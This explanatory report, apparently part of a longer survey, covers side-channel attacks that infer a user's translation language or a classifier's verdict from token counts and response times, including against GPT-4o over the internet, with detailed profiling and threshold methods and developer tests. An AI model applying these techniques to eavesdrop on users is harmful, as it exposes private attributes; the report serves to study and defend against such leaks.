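| French | 1.24 | 0.84 | 89.9% | 0.93 | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| Spanish | 1.21 | 0.83 | 55.8% | 1.00 | 58.9% | 64.9% |
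| Italian | 1.19 | 0.82 | 69.8% | 0.95 | 41.4% | 50.1% |
| German | 1.18 | 0.84 | 62.0% | 0.95 | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Portuguese | 1.12 | 0.79 | 70.9% | 0.98 | 76.1% | 33.0% |
| Dutch | 1.11 | 0.76 | 94.1% | 0.94 | 46.9% | 85.7% |
| Japanese | 1.27 | – | – | 1.06 | 99.2% | 100% |
| Arabic | 1.60 | – | – | 1.24 | 100% | 100% |
| Hindi | 2.55 | – | – | 1.88 | 100% | 100% |

Languages with their own scripts raise the averages. Without Chinese, Korean and Russian, the average on Tower is 74%. Without the five languages at or near 100%, the averages on M2M100 and MBart50 are 61% and 67%. All three are far better than chance, but an attacker distinguishing only Western European languages would be wrong fairly often.

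#### Why the attack confuses similar languages

Zhang and colleagues report the lowest success rates among the Romance languages, which the attack sometimes mistakes for one another. French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian use the same one-byte letters, build words in similar ways and share many word parts, so their texts have similar lengths in both bytes and tokens. On Tower, Spanish and Italian differ by about 2% in both columns.

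The attack confuses languages that have similar token counts, whether or not they are related. German is not a Romance language, but it is right next to Spanish and Italian in the table and has the second-lowest success rate on Tower. Korean is the best example. Tower's vocabulary contains so little Korean that a Korean text needs 3.2 times as many tokens as an English one, and the attack is never wrong when it guesses Korean. On M2M100, Korean needs only 1.2 times as many tokens as English, almost the same as Spanish, and the success rate falls to 60%.

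The positions don't explain every result. Dutch is close to Portuguese on both models, yet its success rate is 94% on Tower and 47% on M2M100. The columns are based on human translations, which can differ in length from a model's own, and the table doesn't show how widely each language's points scatter.

#### How many requests the attacker needs

On Tower the success rate was 48.0% after one request, 66.3% after 10, 76.5% after 30 and 82.5% after 50. More requests help because averaging reduces the effect of variation between replies. The test sentences are short, with 21 words on average according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), so one unusual name can noticeably change the density of a single reply. In the invented example, density varies by 0.3 from one reply to the next, but the average of 50 replies typically varies by only 0.3/√50 = 0.04. Two languages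 whose densities differ by 0.1 would be nearly indistinguishable after one request but fairly easy to tell apart after 50.

The rate was still rising between 30 and 50 requests, so a regular customer might reveal more than these figures suggest. But the attacker has to know which requests belong together. Someone who translates into Spanish in the morning and German in the afternoon would produce an average that matches neither language.

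#### Other source languages and other texts

The attack also works when the source language isn't English. On Tower, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 92.0% from French, 93.3% from Spanish and 77.7% from Russian. On M2M100, the rates are 81.3%, 80.4% and about 75%. The higher figures for Tower are partly due to a change in the candidate languages. When the source is Spanish, the attacker has to recognise English, which the attack identified every time, instead of Spanish, the hardest target. On the eight target languages common to both tests, the average is still higher from Spanish (about 92%) than from English (about 86%). From Russian, the attack recognised Spanish translations only 36.7% of the time.

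A profile made from one kind of text also works on another, at least within edited prose. Zhang and colleagues used profiles made from FLORES-200, whose sentences come from Wikipedia, to attack translations of European Parliament speeches (EuroParl). The success rate on Tower was 79.1%, compared with 82.5% on FLORES-200.

#### What the success rate measures

The success rate is the precision of the attacker's guesses. A rate of 100% for Chinese means that every guess of Chinese was right, though the attacker may have missed some Chinese translations. Precision also depends on how common each language is, and the test used each one equally often. Suppose an attack recognises 90% of Dutch translations and mistakes 1% of all other translations for Dutch. Then 92% of the "Dutch" guesses are right if one user in nine translates into Dutch, but only 48% are right if one in a hundred does. An attacker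 who knows how common each language is can allow for this, but still needs stronger evidence to conclude that a user translates into a rare language.

### How much of this comes from the token count?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Tower using one feature at a time. Density and the byte ratio each gave a success rate of around 70%, with density slightly higher, while using both gave 82.5%. They report a similar pattern for the other two models.

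The byte ratio uses only the lengths of the encrypted request and reply, so an observer could reach about 70% even on a service that hid its response times perfectly. The token count adds only about 12 points. Those 12 points are a better estimate of what the timing side channel adds than the full 82.5%. Density alone doesn't isolate the token count either, because calculating it also requires the length of the output.

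How much the token count helps an attacker probably varies a lot between languages. On Tower, Korean and Spanish translations are almost the same length in bytes, so the byte ratio can hardly separate them, but the density of Spanish is more than twice that of Korean. Russian translations are so long in bytes that an attacker wouldn't need the token count to recognise them.

Fairer tokenizers would reduce this contribution without hiding the language. If every language needed the same number of tokens for the same content, p would be 1 everywhere and a language's relative density would equal its relative number of bytes. The token count would then add no information, but an attacker could still use the byte ratio. OpenAI's tokenizers have moved in this direction for Hindi. Hindi takes 2.55 times as many bytes as English, so with the premiums above, its density was about half that of English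 on GPT-4's tokenizer and is 1.6 times that of English on GPT-4o's. An attacker could recognise Hindi in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues expected their attack to work better on English-centred models such as OpenAI's, because those had the largest disparities between languages. OpenAI has since narrowed many of these gaps, which weakens the argument, but narrower gaps don't always bring the densities of two languages closer together. Serval's premiums for Spanish and Italian on OpenAI's tokenizer are 1.26 and 1.40. Combined with the byte lengths in the table, these put the two densities about 13% apart, compared with 2% on Tower, so the pair may have become easier to distinguish.

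Compression would weaken the byte ratio. Arnett and colleagues found that a language that takes four times as many bytes as English takes only about 1.7 times as many after compression with gzip, a common method on the web. They compressed whole collections of text, but single short replies compress less well. The languages still differed in size after compression, so an attacker who profiled the compressed replies would still have some information about the language.

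### Could token density reveal the language of any answer?

Since density alone gave about 70%, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn a user's language from almost any task on most language models, even when nothing is being translated. Density has the advantage of needing only the reply. The byte ratio is useful only if output length depends predictably on input length, as it does in translation but not when someone asks a chatbot a question.

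The experiment doesn't test this suggestion, because all the replies were translations, and density depends on the kind of text as well as the language. Ovcharov found that Ukrainian took 10% to 17% more tokens per word in encyclopedia articles than in news reports, depending on the tokenizer. Longer words may explain part of this difference, in which case the density changes less. But on Tower the densities of the six Western European languages are all within about 11% of one another, so a fairly small shift could make one language look like another. A chatbot's answers also contain computer code, tables, numbers and links, whose density has little to do with the language around them.

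A few easily identified languages also raise the 70% average considerably. If density alone identified Chinese, Korean and Russian every time, as the full attack did, the other six languages averaged only about 55%. The 70% average also came from 50 replies of the same kind, while a chatbot user's last 50 answers would be much more mixed.

Hidden reasoning also hinders an attacker who works from the response time. In the o4-mini example from the previous section, only about one token in nine was visible, so the density would appear to be about a ninth of its true value, and this apparent density would change with every question.

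A more modest version of the suggestion is plausible for models that answer without hidden reasoning. With Tower's tokenizer, the density of Chinese is less than half that of English, and a shift of 10% or 17% between kinds of text wouldn't hide that difference. The same comparison would fail on a model with a different vocabulary, such as DeepSeek's, where Chinese takes about as many tokens and bytes as English and so has nearly the same density.

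## How does the token count give away the result of a classification?

When a language model sorts a text into one of two classes and then explains its choice, it often writes longer explanations for one class than for the other. An observer who knows the output token count can use this difference to guess the class. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues guessed correctly about 65% of the time on Google's Gemma 2 with a neutral prompt, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their success rate was about 79% when the prompt exaggerated the model's tendency to write longer explanations for one class.

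The attacker has less evidence here than in the translation attack. If someone translates 50 texts into Korean, the attacker can use all 50 responses to infer the target language. But each classified text gets its own result, so the attacker usually has to guess it from a single response.

### Why explanations differ in length

Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers that name the class first and then give reasons. Their real-world examples include Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which sorts customers' questions into product groups, and Google's Med-PaLM, which generates medical diagnoses with reasons. Developers ask for reasons because these can make the classifications more accurate and let people check them.

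In one of the test tasks, the model reads two arguments about the death penalty and decides whether they make the same point. Gemma 2 wrote longer explanations when it answered "not similar". Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that explaining a difference means describing both arguments, while one description is enough for two arguments that make the same point.

The prompt can widen or narrow this gap. Developers often include a few worked examples, known as few-shot examples, to show the model what to do without further training. Here each example consists of an input, the right class and an explanation. The model tends to copy the length of the explanations as well as their content, so a developer who explains one class more fully can enlarge the leak without noticing.

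To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues took all 12 two-class tasks from Natural Instructions, a public collection of tasks with instructions written by people. The collection contains no explanations, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write a short version (one sentence) and a long version (three sentences). They then compared three kinds of prompt, each with the same number of examples per class:

- Unbiased examples have explanations of the same length for both classes, either all short or all long.
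- Strengthening examples have long explanations for the class that the model already explains at greater length, and short ones for the other.
- Opposing examples have the lengths the other way round.

### How the attack works

The attacker knows the task but not the few-shot examples or the user's text. Not knowing the examples matters little, because the attacker can send requests through the same prompt and see how it affects output length.

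In the profiling phase, the attacker sends 200 inputs, 100 per class, and records the input length, the class and the output token count for each. To correct for input length, the attacker uses a threshold that depends on the input instead of one fixed cut-off:

threshold = α × (input length in bytes) + β

The attacker chooses α and β to maximise a score based on precision, the share of guesses of a class that are right. If P₁ and P₂ are the precisions for the two classes, the score is

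(P₁ + P₂)/2 − θ |P₁ − P₂|

The second term penalises a threshold that works well for one class and badly for the other. Zhang and colleagues set θ to 0.5, so a threshold with precisions of 72% and 68% scores 70 − 2 = 68, while one with 90% and 50% scores 70 − 20 = 50, although both average 70%. At this value of θ, the score always equals the lower of the two precisions, so the attacker is choosing the threshold that makes the lower precision as high as possible.

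Suppose profiling on the death penalty task gives α = 0.05 tokens per byte and β = 40 tokens, and shows that the model writes longer explanations for "not similar". A user submits a pair of arguments 400 bytes long, and the model generates 72 tokens. This is above the threshold of 0.05 × 400 + 40 = 60, so the attacker guesses "not similar". If the arguments had been 900 bytes long, the threshold would have been 85, and the attacker would have guessed "similar" from the same 72 tokens.

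Zhang and colleagues tested each threshold on 200 further inputs, again 100 per class. Their reported success rate is the average of the two precisions, without the penalty. With 200 inputs, a rate near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between tasks could be due to chance.

### Results with exact token counts

With three unbiased examples per class, the attack on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averaged 63.1% when all explanations were short and 66.7% when all were long. On some tasks it exceeded 75%. These figures are the best estimates of the model's own bias, though they still depend on having examples in the prompt.

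Strengthening examples gave an average rate of 72.9% with one per class, 78.1% with two and 79.2% with three, so most of the effect comes from the first pair. If token counts follow bell curves of equal width, the class averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart at a rate of 66.7% and about 1.6 apart at 79.2%.

The table shows the results for each task with strengthening examples, calculated from the figures and differences that Zhang and colleagues list for related tests.

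| What the model decides | Gemma 2 9B, one example per class | Gemma 2 9B, three per class | GPT-4o, three per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two arguments on the death penalty make the same point? (task 145) | 66.2% | 78.8% | 90.5% |
| The same for gun control (146) | 66.8% | 80.5% | 93.3% |
| The same for gay marriage (147) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 91.7% |
| Does a statement clarify an ambiguous query? (227) | 66.8% | 83.5% | 91.0% |
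| Could one event cause another? (391) | 77.7% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Could one event result from another? (392) | 74.0% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Did the user or the assistant write this? (577) | 69.5% | 78.8% | 89.7% |
| Does a summary match a food review? (590) | 69.7% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| Is a post intentionally offensive? (607) | 72.0% | 83.8% | 90.2% |
| Is a query well formed? (673) | 80.8% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
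| Is a comment encouraging or supportive "hope speech"? (679) | 58.8% | 43.5% | 81.7% |
| Is a sentence a question? (879) | 86.0% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| Average | 72.9% | 79.2% | 88.5% |

Few of these verdicts are private. An eavesdropper who learned that a sentence is a question would do little harm, and the experiments did not include medical diagnoses or anything similar. They show that the length of an explanation often depends on the verdict, but the developer of a medical classifier would have to test whether this is also true of that classifier.

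#### Where the attack fails

With opposing examples, the average success rate on Gemma 2 9B fell to about 55%. In some tasks the examples only reduced the natural difference, while in others they reversed it. A reversed difference is just as useful to an attacker, who learns the direction from profiling. The reversed differences were mostly small, but the attack still reached 75% on the task about ambiguous queries.

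On the hope speech task, the attack failed against Gemma 2 9B with every kind of prompt. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model did not strongly tend to explain either class at greater length, and biased examples made a few explanations disproportionately long, which made the threshold unstable. The resulting success rate of 43.5% is below chance, but with only 200 test inputs it could easily be bad luck.

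The task may still be vulnerable despite this failure, because a single threshold uses less information than the full distribution of token counts for each class. If only one class produced very long explanations, for example, an attacker could confidently recognise those few cases and ignore the rest. On GPT-4o, even the simple threshold reached 81.7% on hope speech.

#### Other models and settings

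Zhang and colleagues ran five of the tasks (227, 391, 392, 590 and 879) on seven models, using three strengthening examples per class.

| Model | Average | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.1% | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 80.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 69.7% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.9% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.0% | 63.5% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.4% | 67.8% | 89.3% |
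| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% |

A model's size doesn't predict how much it leaks. GPT-4o mini leaked more than the larger GPT-4o, the smaller Llama leaked less than the larger one, and the middle-sized Gemma leaked more than both the smaller and the larger Gemma.

Randomness in the model's choice of words made little difference either. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most probable next token. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.7, the average on the same five tasks went from 82.9% to 82.1% and 80.8% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 86.9% to 87.1% and 87.8% for GPT-4o. (These figures follow their table, because their text swaps the two models.) A higher temperature makes the model vary how it phrases the same explanation, but the typical length for each class apparently hardly changes.

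### Does the attacker need the token count?

For explanations in ordinary English, the length of the encrypted reply is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the length alone should reveal nearly as much as the token count. Zhang and colleagues' classification attack doesn't use the reply's length, and they don't report how well it would work by itself. The token count may add even less information to the visible lengths than it did in translation, because every explanation is in the same language.

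Timing matters more when the visible reply doesn't contain the explanation. Suppose a bank has a model classify loan applications, stores the explanations for its auditors and sends the customer only the verdict. The reply is almost the same length every time, but if the program waits for the model to finish before it replies, the delay still depends on the length of the explanation. (The size of the reply can also reveal the verdict, since "yes" is one byte longer than "no" and an unpadded TLS record shows the difference.) Timing would also matter if the service padded its replies to a fixed size without delaying them, or if the attacker could measure the model's activity on the server but not see the network traffic.

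When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact token counts with response times measured on a local machine, the average for Gemma 2 9B fell by only a few points. A later section covers the attack on GPT-4o over the internet.

### What a success rate of 80% means

The highest figures depend on examples that favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues gave one class explanations three times as long as the other's, always choosing the class that made the attack easier. A real developer might do something similar by accident, because a verdict such as "offensive" seems to need more justification than "not offensive". But if the developer wrote explanations of similar length for both classes, the figures would be closer to the 63% to 67% for the unbiased prompts.

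Some developers may use no examples at all. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) asked models which company a fake website was imitating. Adding an example to the prompt didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. Other applications select examples from a database to suit each input. Zhang and colleagues expect a database with longer explanations for one class to act like biased examples, but they did not test this.

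The two classes in the test, like the languages in the translation test, were equally common, but the private facts an attacker wants are often rare. Suppose a medical classifier checks for a condition that 1% of users have, and an attack correctly flags 80% of the positive verdicts but wrongly flags 20% of the negative ones. If the classes were equally common, this attack would have a success rate of 80%. Among 10,000 users, however, the classifier reports the condition for 100, and the attack flags 80 of them along with 1,980 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 2,060 flagged users have a positive verdict, so the precision is about 4%.

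A flag therefore raises the probability from 1% to 4%, which is far from proof. With the weaker leak from an unbiased prompt (65% recognised, 35% false alarms), it would rise only to 1.8%. By contrast, the attacker's guess that a user does not have the condition is right more than 99% of the time, but mostly because the condition is rare.

An attacker looking for a rare class would do better with a stricter threshold. If the token counts follow bell curves, an attack with 80% recognition and 20% false alarms could instead recognise about 36% of the positive verdicts with only 2% false alarms, which raises the precision in the medical example to about 15%. Zhang and colleagues' score favours thresholds with similar precision for both classes over these stricter ones, so their results probably understate what an attacker interested in only one class could do.

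Repeated requests help an attacker if they concern the same private fact. If the attack flags 80% of true cases and 20% of the others, each flag multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a user who starts at odds of 1 to 99, three flags in a row raise the odds to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%, and five raise the probability to 91%. This holds only if the errors are independent, which they may well not be, because someone who describes the same symptoms five times will probably get five explanations of similar length.

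McDonald and Bar Or tested their attack, which infers conversation topics, with 10,000 irrelevant conversations for every relevant one. At that ratio, if an attack flagged 80% of relevant conversations and 20% of irrelevant ones, only about one in 2,500 flags would be correct.

### Length differences in newer models

Researchers have since measured response lengths in newer models for purposes other than guessing a class. Their results suggest that the differences persist but vary so much between models and tasks that an attacker would need a new profile for each combination.

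Ji and Kim had several models judge whether a website was a phishing site (a fake site built to steal passwords) and explain the verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote an average of 39.2 words about phishing sites and 32.5 about genuine ones, a difference of 21%. GPT-4.1 wrote almost the same amount about both, 62.8 and 61.6 words, and the Llama model they tested wrote slightly less about phishing sites. Although Gemini wrote more about phishing sites, its average response time was shorter for them, at 2.68 seconds compared with 2.87 for genuine sites. The prompts included a screenshot and the page's code, so the time needed to read them may have outweighed the time needed to write seven more words.

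The length of an explanation can also depend on whether the verdict is right. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined a model that sorted remarks from classroom discussions into categories and explained its choices. For most categories, the explanations were longer when the model had chosen wrongly. The exception was remarks that connect students' ideas with one another, for which the explanations were longer when it had chosen correctly. A profile built from clear cases might therefore work less well on difficult ones. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, leaving out the models' wrong verdicts raised the average success rate by only about one point, though it rose by eight points on Gemma 2 9B in the task of telling user from assistant.

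#### Verdicts after hidden reasoning

Much of the newer evidence concerns reasoning models. Even for a single model, whether right or wrong answers use more tokens can depend on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that GPT-5 generated 86% more tokens for wrong answers than for right ones on the CogniLoad reasoning test. On *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult questions in Korean, GPT-5 instead averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. These averages were 0.59 standard deviations apart, so under the bell-curve assumption an observer could tell right answers from wrong ones about 62% of the time. Most other models in that study showed no detectable difference.

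Reasoning length may reveal more about the input than about the verdict. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, showed six reasoning models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The models generated more reasoning tokens when both posts contained the same slur, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B. The posts were all similar in length, so an observer could not have detected the shared slur from the size of the request. A high token count would suggest a close decision, but wouldn't show which post the model chose.

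The token count can also depend on whether the model knows the answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) compared Arabic questions about facts a model knew with questions about facts it didn't. Gemma 4 12B averaged 561 reasoning tokens for known facts and 1,062 for unknown ones, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B averaged 210 and 412. Qwen 3.6 showed no such difference. In *BiasTrace* (2026), longer reasoning by Qwen 3 models predicted a socially biased answer, even after the analysis controlled for a separate measure of overthinking.

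The private attribute can also be an instruction from the operator. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models multiple-choice questions and instructed them to answer truthfully, to lie, or to answer without regard for the truth. The visible answer was always a single letter, but all three models used fewer reasoning tokens when instructed to be truthful. Morales and colleagues reported this as a difference between groups of answers and did not test whether the token count could identify a single lie.

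### A test for other applications

Zhang and colleagues' criterion is a measurable shift in token counts when the private attribute changes. A developer can test for it without measuring response times. The developer collects inputs for which the attribute is known, with similar input lengths for each value, runs them through the finished application and compares the token counts. The counts must include hidden reasoning and any explanation that the application discards.

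The output format alone can reveal the classification. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a model that checks whether prompts are safe. Its explanation must be the two words "safe prompt" if the prompt is safe, and must list every unsafe word or phrase if it isn't. The model reasons in a fixed number of steps, so only the explanation varies in length. A long response therefore suggests that the prompt is unsafe, and a very long one suggests that it contains a lot of unsafe material.

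The attacker can also be the user. Even if a program that checks text against confidential rules hides its explanations, a user could submit slightly different versions of a text, time the replies and gradually learn what the rules forbid.

If the output format doesn't show whether token counts differ between classes, the developer needs to test enough inputs to detect a difference. About 16/d² inputs per class give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations between two averages, at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang and colleagues used 100 inputs per class for profiling, which is enough to detect a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. A gap of that size would let an attacker guess right 58% of the time. A gap of 0.1 would take 1,600 inputs per class to detect and would let the attacker guess right only 52% of the time.

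With a large enough sample, almost any application will show a measurable shift, so the developer must judge whether the shift is large enough to matter. That depends on how rare the private class is and how often the same person's requests reveal the same fact. Comparing averages can miss a leak, for example if two classes have the same average length but only one produces very short and very long explanations. The result applies only to the model and prompt tested, since a task that is safe on one model can leak on another, as the hope speech task did.

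## Does the attack work over the internet and against a commercial service?

The attack has worked over the internet in the few tests that exist. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues attacked translation models on a distant server and lost almost no accuracy when they replaced exact token counts with measured response times. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, they guessed the result of a classification correctly 74.7% of the time, while sending test requests to track the server's speed. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of that test on a newer commercial model. The speed of some commercial services varies so much that the result may not hold for them.

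### Translation over a long-distance connection

Zhang and colleagues ran Tower, M2M100 and MBart50 on a rented server in Oregon and sent the requests from a rented computer in Ohio. The delay they measured included the time that the request and the reply spent on the network. To remove it, they sent a ping, a tiny message that the other computer returns immediately, and subtracted its round-trip time:

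t ≈ (measured delay) − (round-trip time of a ping)

This correction is rough, because congestion can change between the ping and the request, but it doesn't need to be precise. If a 40-token translation takes 0.8 seconds to generate, misjudging the round trip by 10 milliseconds shifts the estimate by only half a token. An eavesdropper partway along the connection would subtract the round trip between their own position and the server.

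In place of token density, an attacker who has only the time t can use bytes per second. If every token takes c seconds, then

bytes / t = bytes / (c × N) = density / c

The attacker doesn't need to know c, as long as it was the same during profiling. Dividing every density by c rescales one axis of the attacker's chart for all the languages, which doesn't change the Bhattacharyya distance between any two languages' clouds of points. The first term of that distance divides the squared distance between the centres by the variance, and both contain the factor 1/c², so it cancels. It also cancels in the fraction in the second term. The attacker therefore picks the same language as with exact counts.

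This no longer holds if the server's speed changes between profiling and the attack. In the invented example from the section on translation, languages A and B had densities of 3.0 and 2.4. If each token takes 25% longer during the attack than during profiling, a text in language A appears to have a density of 3.0/1.25 = 2.4 and looks like language B. Observing 50 requests averages out random errors in the individual times, but not a slowdown that affects all 50.

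The server in Oregon handled one request at a time, so its speed was steady. The results were close to those with exact counts:

| Model | Exact counts | Measured times | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 82.5% | 83.2% | Spanish, 4.0 points | Italian, 3.6 points |
| M2M100 | 77.3% | 75.8% | German, 14.2 points | Spanish, 4.6 points |
| MBart50 | 80.6% | 81.3% | Japanese, 0.3 points | Spanish, 2.9 points |

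Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences of less than five points to measurement error, including those that favour timing. They don't explain the fall for German on M2M100, from 58.2% to 44.0%. On that model, German has almost the same density as Italian, Dutch and French, so a small shift in the measured times could change many guesses. Each figure is also based on only 50 guesses per language, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

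Distance therefore did little to hinder the attack. The test was easier than a real attack in other ways, because the server had no other customers and returned the translation as plaintext, so Zhang and colleagues did not have to work out its length from encrypted records. They did not try the translation attack on a commercial service.

### Classification with measured times

For classification, Zhang and colleagues first measured response times on a local machine with no network, using Gemma 2 9B with strengthening examples. The success rate was 71.9% with one example per class, 74.9% with two and 75.8% with three. These rates are 1.0, 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points lower than with exact token counts.

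With three examples, nearly all of the loss came from three of the twelve tasks. The success rate fell by 21.7 points for offensive posts (task 607), 9.8 for arguments about the death penalty and 8.2 for arguments about gun control. The other nine tasks lost an average of 0.2 points, which is roughly in line with the correlation of 0.987 between token count and time on this machine. If token counts follow bell curves, that much timing noise should lower the success rate by only about half a point.

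The result on task 607 fell from 83.8% to 62.1%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an imbalance between the classes. The inputs were evenly divided, so the imbalance was presumably in the model's verdicts, which the attacker tries to guess. The attacker's scoring rule favours similar precision for both classes, so it rejected thresholds with a higher average.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule worked well with exact counts. But when one verdict is rare, its precision depends on few replies, so small timing errors can move the chosen threshold a long way. Suppose an attacker's threshold classifies ten of the 200 profiled replies as "offensive", all correctly. If a timing error pushes one inoffensive reply over the threshold, the precision drops from 100% to 91%, and the rule may select a quite different threshold. An attacker could probably recover part of the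 loss with a larger profile or a better rule.

### GPT-4o over the internet

GPT-4o was a harder target because its time per output token varied more than twofold, which can double the estimated token count if the attacker doesn't notice. The 30% variation in network delay matters much less. For a 60-millisecond round trip, that variation is 18 milliseconds, about the time it takes to generate one token.

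Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with this:

- **Raw time.** The attacker assumes that the delay rises in a straight line with the token count and ignores everything else that affects it.
- **Averaged profile.** The attacker measures the service over a longer period and converts times into token counts using the average speed.
- **Concurrent profiling.** The attacker sends a request every minute, records its time to first token and time per output token, and uses the median of the last five measurements to convert the victim's time.

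In an invented example, the victim's answer takes 4.5 seconds. The averaged profile gives a time to first token of 0.5 seconds and 20 milliseconds for each further token, so the attacker estimates 1 + 4.0/0.02 = 201 tokens. But the server is currently slow. The attacker's last five requests took 28, 31, 30, 95 and 29 milliseconds per token, and their median time to first token was 0.6 seconds. With the median time per token, 30 milliseconds, the estimate is 1 + 3.9/0.03 = 131 tokens. The mean time per token, which the 95-millisecond outlier raises to 42.6 milliseconds, would give only 93 tokens.

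Zhang and colleagues found that the class profile, the attacker's record of token counts for each class, is less sensitive to timing variation, so the attacker doesn't have to collect it on the day of the attack. Only the speed measurements have to be recent, and at one request a minute they take just 1,440 requests a day.

In tests on five days, concurrent profiling had the highest average success rate of the three methods and varied least from day to day. On the fifth day it did 6 points better, but on days when the network and the server were fairly stable, all three methods did about equally well.

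#### How much did timing cost the attacker?

Zhang and colleagues note that the 74.7% for GPT-4o is only about a point below their result for the open model, Gemma 2 9B. This comparison understates how much the attack loses by using timing instead of exact token counts, because GPT-4o's counts reveal more than Gemma's. With exact counts and three strengthening examples, the attack reached 88.5% on GPT-4o and 79.2% on Gemma. If the timing test on GPT-4o used the same tasks and prompts, using timing lowered the result by about 14 points on GPT-4o and 3.5 on Gemma.

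Under the bell-curve assumption, a fall in the success rate from 88.5% to 74.7% means the errors in the estimated token count were about one and a half times as large as the normal variation in length within a class. The attack did better than expected, because the noise implied by the correlation of 0.370 between time and token count should have reduced the success rate to about 62%. The server's speed was probably steadier during most of the tests than across the requests used to calculate that correlation.

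#### What made the test easier

Zhang and colleagues recorded a class profile on each of the five days and used the best one, from the fourth day, for all the tests. They picked it by its success on the profiling data, which is fair, because a real attacker could do the same. However, the tests on the first three days used a profile that was recorded later. To do the same, a real attacker would have to record the victim's traffic and analyse it afterwards.

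The attacker's profiling computer was in the same city as the victim, though on a different network. A more distant attacker might reach different servers, whose speed would be a poor guide to the speed of the victim's servers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

They also sent their requests directly to OpenAI. A user normally connects to an application, which then calls the model and may search a database or check the answer before replying. Each extra step adds a delay. The attacker can measure the average delay by using the application as a customer, but any variation in the delay adds to the noise.

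The test also assumed that the answer wasn't streamed. This makes the attack harder, since an observer of a streamed answer can see when the first token arrives and doesn't have to estimate it.

### How steady are commercial services?

The most useful speed measurements for an attacker hold the length of the answer constant, so that any remaining variation is noise. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same request to several commercial services once an hour for five days in July 2025, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 37% for GPT-4o, which corresponds to an error of about 190 tokens in a 512-token answer. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro it was less than 4%, or about 19 tokens.

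Response times varied most for open models hosted by Together AI. Llama 3.1 70B had a coefficient of 135%, and the response time of the larger Llama 3.1 405B ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds. An attacker could learn almost nothing about length from a single response time on such a service, but could use raw times from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were steady enough. Bian and colleagues also varied answer length from 64 to 1,024 tokens and found that longer answers tended to take longer on the services they tested, including GPT-4o.

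These figures aren't corrected for server load. Concurrent profiling would remove the part of the variation that lasts for several minutes, but hourly measurements can't show how large that part is. The location of the profiling computer could also matter, since the coefficient for Llama 3.1 70B was 135% in Wisconsin, 106% in Utah and 43% in South Carolina.

Customers can pay for more consistent speed, which probably also makes them easier to attack. OpenAI's faster service, priority processing, reduced GPT-4o's coefficient of variation from 26% to 16% in a three-day test in September 2025. Together AI's dedicated servers also varied less than its shared ones.

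Some large operators keep their speed within fairly narrow limits even on shared servers. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes the software that Alibaba uses to run language models. Over seven days, the average time per output token stayed below 20 milliseconds in a chat service, a coding assistant and a customer service system, although demand rose every day and fell every night. The software can add servers when the time to first token or the time per output token gets too long, which stabilises the two quantities that an attacker has to estimate. However, the reported times are hourly averages, which hide differences between individual requests. The time per token could also double, from 9 milliseconds to 18, and still stay below 20.

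#### Daily cycles and drift

An attacker's speed measurements go out of date. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied open models hosted by several companies, using data from the last three months of 2025. Several models responded faster in the last week of the data than in their first week on offer. Demand was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) also found daily and weekly cycles, as well as slower changes over the year. An averaged profile mixes busy and quiet hours, which is a good reason to prefer concurrent profiling.

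The frequency of very slow answers also differs between providers, from below 0.3% at some to close to 5% at others in the data of Li and colleagues. At the higher rate, a translation attack based on 50 requests would include two or three such answers, enough to distort an average unless the attacker discards them.

Routing could defeat concurrent profiling. Some applications send each request to whichever provider is currently fastest or cheapest. Using data from such a routing service, Li and colleagues estimate that it raised the average speed of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with the developer's own service. If the victim's request and the attacker's test request go to different providers, the attacker could misjudge the speed by nearly a factor of two.

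#### What other customers' requests do to the timing

A response of the same length can take longer when the server is busy. In an experiment from November 2026, reported in *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez ran the open model Qwen3-8B on an A6000 graphics card, the type that Zhang and colleagues used for their local tests. The model generated about 39 tokens per second for a request running alone and about 18 per request when 49 to 56 were running at once.

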